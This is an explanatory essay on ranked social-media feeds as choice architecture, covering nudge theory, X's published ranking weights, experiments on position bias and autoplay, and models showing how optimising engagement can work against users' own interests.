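# Recommender systems and ranked feeds as choice architecture

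## Choice architecture and the ranked feed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user, usually by predicting what that user will do. Such systems pick the next video on YouTube, the posts at the top of Facebook, Instagram and X, and the products on Amazon's front page. A ranked feed is a scrolling list of posts or videos produced by such a system. Every ranked feed has an objective, the quantity its builders tune it to increase. On commercial platforms, the objective has often been some form of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The company usually picks the objective without giving users a say. Behavioural economists describe this sort of influence as choice architecture, and their standard example is a school cafeteria.

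### The cafeteria

*Nudge*, by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), opens with a fictional story about Carolyn, who runs the food service for a large city school system. She leaves the menus alone and changes only the display. Some schools put the desserts first and others put them last; some have French fries at eye level and others have carrot sticks. Consumption of many items goes up or down by as much as 25 percent. That figure is also fictional, but arrangement does have large effects in real settings. An earlier paper, *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003), cites a study of American retirement plans. Initial enrolment was 49 percent when new employees had to fill in a form to join, and 86 percent when the employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out.

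Choice architecture is the arrangement and presentation of options, which affects what people choose. Whoever arranges the options is a choice architect, even if they don't think of themselves that way. A nudge is a change in the architecture, such as putting fruit at eye level, that predictably alters behaviour without banning any option or changing its cost much. Libertarian paternalism is Thaler and Sunstein's policy of using nudges to steer people toward what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

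Carolyn's friends suggest five things she could do with her new power. She could arrange the food to make the students best off, arrange it at random, try to reproduce what the children would pick "on their own", favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit. Reproducing the children's own choices is circular, because what they pick depends on how Carolyn arranges the food. Random order is neutral in a sense, but it leaves the children at some schools with worse diets than the children at others. Forcing everyone to make an explicit choice is also a design decision, and according to the 2003 paper, many people would rather not have to choose.

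So somebody shapes the choice whatever happens. This is a good argument against anyone who wants no influence at all, but a much weaker one for any particular influence. Carolyn has to put some item first, but it need not be the most profitable one.

### From the lunch counter to the feed

Like a cafeteria, a feed has to put some options first, but its problem is more severe because the options vastly outnumber the places to put them. Eric Johnson (2021) reports in *How Netflix's Choice Engine Drives Its Business* that Netflix cut a catalogue of almost 6,000 titles to about 80 for a given viewer, in an order specific to that viewer. People watched the titles at the top left of the screen more often than those elsewhere. That alone does not show that position causes viewing, since Netflix presumably puts its best guesses there. On a social network, the candidates can be thousands of posts,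 and a phone shows one or two at a time.

A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first, favors frequent posters and recent posts, even though it is the obvious candidate for a neutral order. If someone follows a friend who posts twice a week and a news outlet that posts forty times a day, the feed will contain two posts from the friend and 280 from the outlet each week, so a random stretch of it will mostly be the outlet's posts. Posts from the hour before the user opens the app also appear above posts from the night before, regardless of their content. These effects don't make chronological order a bad choice, and it is familiar and easy to understand. But Thaler and Sunstein observed that, with defaults in general, people tend not to notice the influence of a starting point that looks natural.

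Carolyn's five options carry over fairly well. A platform could order posts for the user's benefit, at random, by what it guesses the user would have picked anyway, by who pays for placement, or for profit. Real systems mix these. Johnson quotes a Netflix executive describing the aim as "maximum happiness per dollar spent" on content, which is partly the viewer's goal and partly the company's. When he asked his students each year for their best and worst examples of choice architecture, they usually named Netflix as both. Some loved it for finding them something to watch, while others couldn't find what they wanted.

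In their survey *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, Jesse and Jannach (2020) catalogued 87 ways of nudging and judged that 14 of them are built into any ordinary recommender. These 14 include putting some items ahead of others, hiding the rest, reducing the effort of searching, and showing what other people liked or bought. A recommender therefore steers users' choices even if its designer adds no other nudges, such as warnings or pre-selected defaults.

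### What a nudge has to satisfy

Thaler used to sign copies of *Nudge* with the words "Nudge for good", which he meant as a plea. His New York Times column *The Power of Nudges, for Good and Bad* (2015) set three conditions for nudging: it should be transparent and never misleading; opting out should be as easy as possible, preferably with a single mouse click; and there should be good reason to believe that the behaviour being encouraged will improve the welfare of the people nudged. He wrote that, as far as he knew, the British and American government teams had kept to these rules, and that the private sector worried him more.

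The welfare condition in *Nudge* is that choice architecture should aim to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves", which rules out an architect imposing his own idea of a good life. Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, repeats that this is the goal of a conscientious choice architect, and calls design that makes wise choices harder "sludge".

Any single post in a ranked feed is easy to avoid, since the user can scroll past it. The ranking as a whole can be much harder to avoid, depending on whether the app offers another order and how deep in the settings that option is. Jesse and Jannach also point out that some recommenders filter items out entirely for a given user, who is then not free to choose them. They note that on a strict reading of Thaler and Sunstein, steering that does not benefit the user isn't a nudge. Under the looser definition given above, a feed can count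 as a nudge regardless of who profits from it, and whether it is a good nudge remains a separate question.

### Where the comparison with a cafeteria breaks down

Everyone in Carolyn's cafeteria walks past the same counter, but a feed is personalised, so two people who open the same app at the same moment see different feeds. The feed also changes as the user scrolls, because each pause, click or skip becomes data for the next prediction. Most of this is hidden from the user. A pupil can see both the carrots and the fries and ask why the fries are at the back, whereas a user cannot see which posts the system left out or why it selected the ones on the screen.

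Yeung (2016), a legal scholar, coined the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that is continually updated using data. She contrasts a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle the same way, including ambulances. The app suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, the app works out a new one from the car's position and live traffic data. Neither forces the driver to do anything. Yeung describes data flowing in three directions in such a system. Data about a user's behaviour reshapes that user's own choices. It also goes back to the choice architect, who can store it and use it for something else. Finally, trends across the whole population reshape everybody's choices. A speed hump affects a car or two at a time, while one change at Facebook can reach millions of people at once. As an example of what can go wrong, Yeung cites an experiment in which Facebook altered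 the feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without notifying them, to test whether the emotions in the posts they saw spread to what they wrote.

Yeung calls hypernudges extremely powerful, basing her case on how the systems work and on legal and political theory. In 2020, Jesse and Jannach found only modest experimental evidence. Eight of the eleven user studies in their survey reported that at least one nudge added to a recommender changed behaviour, but samples were typically around a hundred people, and only two papers looked at long-term effects. Experiments on feeds are needed to measure how much a feed's order matters.

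Satellite navigation is also Thaler and Sunstein's favourite example of a good nudge. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, calls it paternalism about means, not ends, because the device has better information about the roads but the driver chooses the destination. This distinction seems the most useful way to describe the problem with feeds. A feed also uses live data to adjust its recommendations constantly, but on most platforms the user never states a goal. The system infers one from the user's behaviour, or the company sets it.

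### Three things "what she wants" can mean

Suppose a woman opens a video app at 10 p.m. and watches short clips until 1 a.m. When asked to rate each clip, she rates half of them poor. At breakfast, she wishes she had stopped at 11.

Her three hours of watching are her revealed preference, which is what an observer infers she wants from her behavior. Her clip-by-clip ratings are her stated preference, which is what she says she wants. Reflective endorsement is the approval a person gives after consideration, away from the moment of scrolling, and she withholds it in her wish at breakfast. It can concern the clips themselves or the way the app chooses them. She might be happy with every cooking video she saw and still object to an app that starts the next one automatically.

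A system that learns only from viewing time would count the evening as a success, even though her ratings were mixed and at breakfast she judged the last two hours a mistake. Economists often start from revealed preference, but Thaler and Sunstein do not equate it with welfare, because people sometimes make choices they would change if they had full information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower.

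A viewer who regrets at breakfast that she was still watching at midnight may have been enjoying herself then and may merely be tired now. Lades and Delaney (2024), in *Self-control failures, as judged by themselves*, explain why trusting her later judgment over her earlier one needs an argument. They therefore count something as a self-control failure only if the person tried to resist at the time and gave in anyway. If she put the phone down at 11:15 and picked it up again, she tried to stop, which shows that she wanted to. But the definition leaves out things people do automatically, as Lades and Delaney acknowledge. It would therefore miss viewers who never thought about stopping, and there could be many of them when a feed keeps playing by itself.

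### Does the test presuppose settled preferences?

The economist Robert Sugden thinks there is a deeper problem with the phrase "as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he finds two readings of the phrase in *Nudge*.

On one reading, a person's judgement is whatever she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This assumes that errors hide an inner rational agent with stable preferences. Sugden sees no psychological grounds for believing in this agent, and Thaler and Sunstein don't supply an independent way to tell which choices are errors. Even a person who makes no errors might choose differently when the food is in a different order. In that case, removing errors would not help Carolyn decide where to put the cake.

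The other reading covers people who admit to a failure of self-control. At a dinner party, Thaler took away a bowl of cashews that his guests were finishing off, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that these guests wanted the nudge but doubts that such cases are common. He imagines Jane, who knows the dietary advice but usually picks the cake anyway, and drafts eight statements she might make about her choice. She might say that she gets a lot of pleasure from sweet food and has no great wish to reach old age, that all her grandparents were thin and died fairly young, or that expert advice keeps changing. Only one of the eight statements admits to a failure.

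Sunstein replied by distinguishing three kinds of case. Often people have a clear prior aim and the nudge helps them reach it, as when a forgetful heart patient gets text messages about his medication. Others know they have a self-control problem and welcome the help. About 70 percent of some 200 people he surveyed online agreed that they had some issue of self-control, which he took as preliminary evidence against Sugden's guess. In the third kind of case, the nudge itself produces the preference. Mary, enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with thin coverage, likes it and has no interest in switching, but she would have liked the expensive plan if that had been the default. Sunstein concedes that the test cannot determine which of the two plans is better for Mary. It still rules out any plan she would dislike once she had it. To decide among the remaining plans, the choice architect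 has to inquire directly into welfare or look at what informed people actively choose.

*Better off, as judged by themselves* (Sugden, 2017), a rejoinder to Sunstein's paper of the same title, points out that the survey asked about any issue of self-control, "large or small", and opened with the words "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. Sugden would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that locks the gambler out for a while, and gamblers used it on about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. His main point is that in a case like Mary's, if her judgement of what is good for her shifts with the context, it cannot determine which context she should be in. Her judgement may also change again after the nudge, since another framing next week could make her regret the plan she was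 pleased with.

Sunstein seems to have the stronger argument about self-control, at least for feeds. The woman who means to stop at eleven and fails has a settled aim, and a feed that works against it fails the test on either man's account. But much of what a feed does resembles the case of Mary's health plan. A new user with no strong interests might be shown mostly politics or mostly cooking, come to like whichever she was shown, and sincerely say so when asked. Her approval would then rule out neither feed, and the company would need another basis for choosing between them. Feeds may also alter preferences over months, which makes this problem worse.

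## How a feed scores posts, and how the order steers choice

Each time a new user opens the app, it runs a calculation that determines whether her feed fills up with politics or cooking. Most companies use a similar method, though the details differ. X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its version, including the numbers it uses to rank posts.

### From billions of posts to one screen

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages in building a feed. The platform first removes items that break its rules. Next it gathers candidates, which are items the user might care about. The pool can run to billions of items, so this step has to be quick and crude. The ranking stage then scores each candidate for this user at this moment and sorts them by score. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the order for other reasons, such as breaking up a run of posts from one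 source, because a repetitive feed may get more clicks today but put people off over the long term.

X's main feed, "For You", follows this plan fairly closely. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that accompanies the published code, describes two streams of candidates: posts from accounts the user follows, and posts that a machine-learning model finds elsewhere on the network. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site, the system drops some posts before it scores any. These are duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted or containing words she has muted.

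Other checks come after the ranking. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's account of the code, explains that the system selects 50 posts but shows only 35, keeping 15 spare to replace any that these checks remove.

### Predictions and weights

To score a candidate post, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking it, replying or watching for a long time. The model learns from records of what people did with earlier posts. A predicted like of 0.20 means an estimated 20% chance that the user will like the post when it appears, or about one like in every five similar cases. Platforms can also predict how the user would answer a survey question about the post, or give the post a score that is the same for every viewer, such as how likely it is to be spam.

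A feed needs a single order, so the system has to turn these predictions into one number. The traditional method is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight 2 × probability of action 2) + …

Each weight is the number of points the company gives to that action. Moehring and colleagues call the whole formula a value model.

Suppose post A has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B has a 0.08 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply. If a like and a reply both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.13, so A goes first. If a reply has a weight of 5 instead, A scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and B scores 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.33, so B goes first. The two posts tie when a reply has a weight of 3.

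The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases. Even if its model predicted perfectly how often people reply, the company, as choice architect, would still have to judge whether a reply is worth two likes or twenty. It might favour replies because it thinks conversation is good for people, or because each reply brings somebody else back to the app. Facebook used a points system of this kind in 2018, with a comment worth many times as much as a like.

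In some newer systems, a neural network produces the score directly, without a fixed formula. The company still judges how much each kind of past behaviour is worth, but it assigns those values before training the network, which then learns to predict them.

### How companies choose between versions

Companies tune these systems with A/B tests. They randomly assign some users to the current version and others to a new one, then compare the groups on a metric such as minutes spent per day. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be chance must come from the change.

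The metric a company uses to judge changes to its feed matters as much as the weights in the scoring formula. The metric is also an objective, and arguably the more important one, because it determines which formulas the company keeps. In an invented example, engineers raise the weight on replies and test the change. After two weeks, people with the new version spend 31 minutes a day on the app, against 30 for everyone else. After six months, 60 percent of them still use it, against 63 percent of the others. The company would adopt the change if it decided after two weeks based on minutes, but drop it if it waited six months and decided based on retention, the share of people who still use the app.

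According to Moehring and colleagues, TikTok's two key metrics are retention and time spent. They write that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which makes it tempting to decide after two weeks. They propose using a holdout group, a set of users whom the company exempts from its changes for a long period so that it can measure their combined effect. They want platforms to run such experiments continuously, for at least twelve months at a time, and to publish the results.

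### X's weights in 2023

Twitter first released its code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, examined it in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He found an engagement-prediction system like those most large platforms use. He considered the formula and its weights the most important disclosure, since no major platform had published them before. Twitter had to publish the weights separately because engineers adjust them so often that they were stored outside the code.

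The documentation Twitter posted that April gave a like 0.5 points, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author answered got 75, and a report got −369. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* highlights these last two figures. The table compares these weights with those X published in August 2026, as Antipov lists them.

| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
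| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | not listed |
| Quote | not listed | 5 |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Sending by direct message | not listed | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one weight for "show less often", mute and block) | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | included above | −58.8 |
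| Blocking the author | included above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023 a reply was worth 27 likes, and in August 2026 it was worth ten. Both are far above the tipping point of three, so post B from the earlier example would have beaten post A in either year. But even a small chance of negative feedback can reverse that. With the August 2026 weights, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.29. If the predicted chance that this user would press "not interested" on B were 0.005, B would lose 0.216 points and fall to about 0.07, below A. Narayanan approved of the high weight on negative feedback in 2023 because it lets users improve their feeds by taking some time to tell the system what they don't want.

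The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of Twitter Blue subscribers. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that paying could double an author's score among people who didn't follow them and quadruple it among those who did. This resembles Carolyn's option of favouring the suppliers who pay her. But as Narayanan points out, doubling a score doesn't double the number of readers. A post that goes from 0.10 to 0.20 stays last if every other post on the screen scores more than 0.25, but it might move from last to first if the others all score 0.15.

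### What X has changed since

In January 2026 X published the code for a rewritten system, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The old system relied on hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are inputs that engineers design themselves, such as a measure of how often two people interact. According to the guide to the new code, X has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". A single transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now makes the predictions.

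People still set the weights. X published its working values in August 2026, including 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one particular viewer will like or report a post, not counts of likes and reports. Many readers misunderstood this and thought one report would cancel 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to explain it. According to the note, the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the average chance of a like. The negative weight is large so that such a rare event can affect the score. For example, if a post has a 2 percent chance of a like and a 0.002 percent chance of a report, the like adds 0.01 points and the report subtracts about 0.005.

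X also made it harder to bury a post with an organised campaign. A report or block affects the ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have much less effect. Reports mainly affect whether people with similar habits see the post.

Narayanan praised the 2023 system for apparently not predicting dwell, meaning whether the user will pause on a post while scrolling. He argued that people often can't help staring at things they would never share or like, so a feed that rewards staring will amplify trash. The predicted actions listed in Antipov now include long viewing.

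After adding up the points, X adjusts the result. It multiplies the score of any post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so that post needs a score a third higher to tie with one from an account the user follows. Each further post by the same author gets a steeper discount, down to a quarter of the original score. A separate step then spreads out posts that resemble each other. X also boosts small accounts, and in August it directly chose a position for their new posts with few views, which it aimed to lift to about 15th or 16th place.

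The newest release dates from early December 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude and has tracked the weight on "not interested" since the summer. It went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes made the penalty exactly 10 percent larger each time, and the last made it 5 percent larger. It looks as if somebody is adjusting the weight by round percentages, perhaps with an A/B test after each change, rather than estimating it from data. Meanwhile the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. So "not interested" subtracts more points than it did in August, but it now cancels 78.7 likes, down from 86.4.

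The December code also has labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that when a post has the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted" in its ranking. Post B, which depends on its replies, would then keep only the points for its likes and fall behind A. Mick thinks this rule is probably live, but he can't confirm it because one switch is missing from the public code. X has also built a 70 percent cut for strangers' posts that get more than seven reposts per hundred likes or unusually many link clicks, but has left it switched off. X calls this "negativity". Both rules suggest that X's engineers don't trust the plain engagement formula to pick good posts and are correcting it by hand.

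### What the code cannot show

X's product head, Keith Coleman, said the company wants outsiders to audit and criticise its ranking code, Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub*. Outsiders can now see how much X values a reply and how heavily it discounts posts from strangers. They still can't work out why a particular post reached a particular person, because that depends on the trained model, and X has released the model's design without the numbers it learned. According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, X also withheld the advertising auction and blanked out several thresholds in its safety rules.

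Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered the January version less transparent than it looked because a transformer now selects the posts. Narayanan had argued in 2023 that a recommender's behaviour generally depends more on its training data than on its code. A company may also have good reason to withhold a trained model, since it could expose users' private behaviour.

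Published code shows how a system orders posts, but measuring how much that order affects users takes an experiment.

### Position bias

People are more likely to look at the top of a list than at the bottom, and they can't click on what they haven't looked at. A simple model of this multiplies two probabilities:

P(click) = P(the user looks at that position) × P(click, if she sees the post)

Suppose users look at the first position in a feed 90 percent of the time and at the fifth 40 percent of the time. A mediocre post is first and a better post is fifth. Of the users who see each post, 10 percent click the mediocre one and 18 percent click the better one. Because more users see the first position, the mediocre post still gets more clicks per 10,000 feeds, with 10,000 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 900 compared with 10,000 × 0.4 × 0.18 = 720 for the better post.

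This also distorts the data that the system learns from. The log shows a click rate of 9 percent for the mediocre post and 7.2 percent for the better one. A model trained on those rates without correction will predict that people prefer the mediocre post and put it first again, where it will get more clicks that seem to confirm the ranking. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it has the same distortion.

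Engineers can correct for the effect of position if they know how often people look at each position. Dividing 9 percent by 0.9 gives 10 percent, and dividing 7.2 percent by 0.4 gives 18 percent, which are the true figures. To learn how often people look, the company can show some users the same posts in random order and measure how clicks fall off down the page, though those users get a worse feed for a while. The correction also assumes that position affects only whether people look at a post, not what they think of it once they see it. This assumption is doubtful in web search, where research has found that people sometimes judge a result as more relevant or credible because it ranks high.

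### The Reddit experiment

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, tested the effect of a post's position in a social feed. They took snapshots of ten posts each from r/popular, the page of trending posts that Reddit shows to visitors who haven't logged in. They rotated the posts so that each one appeared in every position for some participants but kept the same neighbours. Half of the versions showed each post's vote and comment counts, and half hid them.

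The 585 participants were American adults who had used Reddit. Each saw three snapshots and had two minutes for each to choose one to three posts they would like to read more about. They then rated six of the posts, some chosen and some not, on personal relevance, quality and whether the post seemed exaggerated or misleading.

Moving a post from first place to somewhere between sixth and tenth lowered the odds that people chose it by about 40 percent. The drop in raw counts was a little smaller. First place drew 628 of the 4,733 choices, while places six to ten drew about 411 each, or roughly a third fewer. Fourth place, however, drew more choices than second or third.

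The effect of position is large compared with the effects of what is supposed to guide people's choices, such as interest in a topic. Moving a post from the lower half of the page to the top raised the odds that a participant chose it by about 67 percent (1 divided by 0.6). The odds were about 40 percent higher when the participant had said beforehand that the post's topic interested her. Only the post's community seemed to matter more than position. The odds roughly doubled when participants had named that community as one they visit, though this estimate is imprecise because only 124 people came across a community they had named.

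When asked how they had picked a post, 94 percent mentioned its content and only 4.6 percent mentioned its place on the page. Someone can choose a post entirely for its content and still have been more likely to choose it because it was at the top, since she compared it with fewer alternatives. Asking users whether the order affects them is therefore a poor way to find out.

A post's rank changed how likely people were to choose it but had no detectable effect on how they rated it. The two-part formula predicts the lack of effect on ratings, because the researchers directed people to particular posts in the rating phase, so everyone looked at what they were rating.

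Showing the vote and comment counts made no clear difference. It raised the odds of choosing a post by an estimated 14 percent, but the plausible range was from a 23 percent decrease to a 63 percent increase, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Every post on that page was already popular, so the counts may have been less informative than they would be elsewhere.

The participants looked at screenshots and had to choose something. On a real feed, people can scroll past everything, and most feeds are much longer than ten posts. I suspect position matters more there, because a post in 60th place often never reaches the screen, but this experiment can't show whether that's true.

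Chan and colleagues worry that ranking by popularity reinforces itself, because the top post gets more engagement for being at the top. They cite an experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who split visitors to a music site into separate groups and offered each group the same songs. When people could see a ranking and the download counts in their own group, the gap between hits and flops widened, and quality explained only part of a song's success. Chan and colleagues suggest that platforms could weaken this cycle by shuffling the top few posts, which would also make votes and comments a better guide to which posts people like.

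### Hotels in random order

The travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order instead of its usual ranking. In *The Power of Rankings*, Raluca Ursu (2018) used those searches to separate the effect of a hotel's position from that of its quality. Ordinary data can't separate these effects, just as it can't for Netflix's top-left titles.

Customers were more likely to click on a hotel when it was higher on the page, but position made no difference to which of the clicked hotels they booked. As on Reddit, the order affected what people considered and didn't seem to change how they judged it. The order can still affect bookings, because customers don't book hotels they haven't opened.

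Hotel customers, though, have a stated goal and are about to spend a lot of money, so they have good reason to read carefully once they open a page. Someone scrolling through short videos has much less reason to compare them, and the videos often start before she has decided anything.

### Autoplay

Order has its strongest effect under autoplay, where the top-ranked video starts unless the viewer stops it. Like automatic enrolment in a pension plan, autoplay sets a default but leaves people free to choose otherwise, in this case with a single click. It also makes viewing time even harder to interpret, because the log may look the same whether a viewer chose a second episode or just let it play.

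*An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner and colleagues, 2024) tested autoplay with 76 Netflix users in the United States. Turning autoplay off reduced average daily viewing and shortened sessions. The study is better evidence that autoplay increases viewing than of the size of the increase, because the sample was small and participants could tell whether autoplay was on. It also did not show that the extra viewing was unwanted. Participants were split on whether autoplay's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and they answered without knowing the experiment's results.

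## Why engagement is a poor guide to what people want

A company that ranks by engagement treats what users do as evidence of what they want, so any change that keeps people watching longer, such as autoplay, counts as an improvement.

For many things, it is reasonable to infer what people want from what they do. Kleinberg and co-authors (2023) imagine a "smart pantry" that orders food for its owner based on what she eats. It always orders the milk, and sometimes adds a sample of something new that she turns out to like. But she eats Doritos whenever they are in front of her, so the pantry keeps buying more. This happens even though the manufacturer wants her to enjoy the pantry for years, so that she buys another or tells her friends. The pantry fails because it interprets her eating the same way for Doritos as for milk.

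### Two selves and one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of scrolling in which the platform's only goal is its users' welfare, but it can observe only how long they stay.

Each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows how visits usually turn out. The model has four parameters:

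- v is the average value of a post to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time a post takes.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the deliberate self wants another.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness", as with food that is hard to stop eating.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self still wants to be there. The user sees one post for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Each is worth v − W to her, after subtracting what she gave up. In the second phase she has had enough, and further posts are worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when a post fails to hook her. She sees one extra post with probability p, a second with probability p²,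 and so on, or p/(1 − p) on average, and each costs her W. Therefore:

expected time = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Raising p makes visits longer and lowers users' utility. If p is zero and the value of a post is fixed, only a higher q can make visits longer, and longer visits then do mean happier users.

Suppose a user watches feeds of one-minute clips. A minute of clips is worth 2 to her while she is interested, and a minute of her next-best activity is worth 1.

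| | Feed A | Feed B | Feed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes she wants, 1/(1 − q) | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Chance that a clip hooks her, p | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Minutes she stays | 11 | 19 | 19 |
| Net value of the visit to her | 9 | 1 | 17 |

She wanted ten minutes of either feed, but she overruns by one minute on feed A and by nine on feed B, and B leaves her much worse off. In an A/B test that measured viewing time, B would beat A and tie with C, although C is worth 17 times as much to her as B.

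The deliberate self can still quit the app. Suppose the company starts from feed B and makes the clips slightly harder to stop watching. When p reaches 10/11, or about 0.91, the average visit lasts 20 minutes and is worth nothing to the user. If p goes any higher, a visit is worth less than nothing, so she stops opening the app and her viewing time falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the feed that maximises viewing time always leaves the user with zero utility. The company would see its engagement numbers improve steadily until she quit.

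Some moreishness can be good for users, because clips that are hard to resist are often more enjoyable. Suppose a clip's value rises from 2 toward 2.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. A visit is then worth 10 at p = 0, 11 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.9. The best feed for this user is somewhat moreish, but the feed that maximises her viewing time is still worth nothing to her.

People can also spend more time and gain less without acting on impulse, when it takes longer to get what they came for. A cook who needs one technique might watch a five-minute video worth 3 a minute, for a net gain of 10 after subtracting 1 a minute for her time. If the app stretches the lesson over ten minutes worth 1.4 each, she stays twice as long and gains 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed that maximises time differs from the one that maximises utility, the time-maximising feed either is more moreish or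 keeps the deliberate self interested for longer with posts of lower value.

The model treats the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones, and Sugden's doubts about whether people have an inner rational agent apply to that choice. But users' behaviour can reveal a conflict. Some people avoid an app for days and then spend hours on it once they open it, which is hard to explain with a single consistent set of preferences. Viewing time includes those hours but doesn't reflect the avoidance.

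### Salad and potato chips

When party guests empty a bowl of potato chips, the host can't tell whether to refill it. They may love chips, or they may wish he would take the bowl away, as Thaler's guests did with the cashews. If they had finished the salad, he could safely bring more. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that how well engagement reflects what a platform's users want likewise depends on the content the platform has to choose from. They call the range of combinations of p, q and v that this content can produce the platform's "content manifold".

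Maximising viewing time works well when no post is very likely to hook the user and all posts have about the same value, as might be true of a library of piano lessons. The paper gives a formula for the most that a user can lose under these conditions. For example, if no post has more than a 5 percent chance of hooking her, every post has a value within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible feed would hold her for ten minutes, then she loses at most about 1.1 out of roughly 10 when the feed ranks by viewing time.

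A platform can't observe p, q or v directly. Someone who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for the user's benefit would have the same problem with only the user's clicks to work from. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence besides clicks.

A platform could ask users how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths. Very long visits happen mostly because of whichever self is harder to satisfy, so as visits get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if p is greater than q and rises if q is greater than p. The platform could also ask people how long they want to spend and compare the answer with how long they stay. A user who wants ten minutes and stays for 19 has overrun by nine, which implies that p is 0.9. Minimising this overrun would be a bad objective, though, because people who never open the app don't overrun.

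If visits get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably closer to chips. Responses to a prompt that suggests taking a break are also informative. Someone who still wants to watch will dismiss it, but someone who is there only because clips keep hooking her now has a chance to leave. If many people leave as soon as the prompt appears, p is high. Autoplay can help compare types of video. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science lessons, gossip is probably more moreish. The drop in Netflix viewing without autoplay likewise suggests that some of the viewing was impulsive, though it might also reflect the small effort of pressing play.

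### Temptation and enrichment

The two-selves model is about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look instead at which item people pick, as on Netflix or YouTube. In their model, every item has some enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and some temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

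choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low λ means that temptation dominates. The user can always choose an outside option, such as studying or sleeping, instead of a recommended item.

Recommending the most enriching film has no benefit if the user watches something else, so the best recommendation depends on the alternatives. One of the three authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for almost four hours, as a first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The same author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

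The paper compares a student who should be revising for an exam with a person who might otherwise gamble online. The numbers below are invented, and λ is set to 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture video | 6 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Popular science show | 4 | 7 | 6.25 |
| Cat video | 2 | 7 | 5.75 |
| Studying (student's outside option) | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Gambling (gambler's outside option) | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |

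If the app offers the gambler the science show, he watches it and gets 4, but if it offers him the lecture, he gambles and gets nothing. The student would also watch the science show and get 4, but studying would have given her 8. The lecture is a better recommendation for her because she would ignore it and go back to studying. A system that ranks by clicks would recommend the science show to both of them, and one that ranks by enrichment would recommend the lecture to both.

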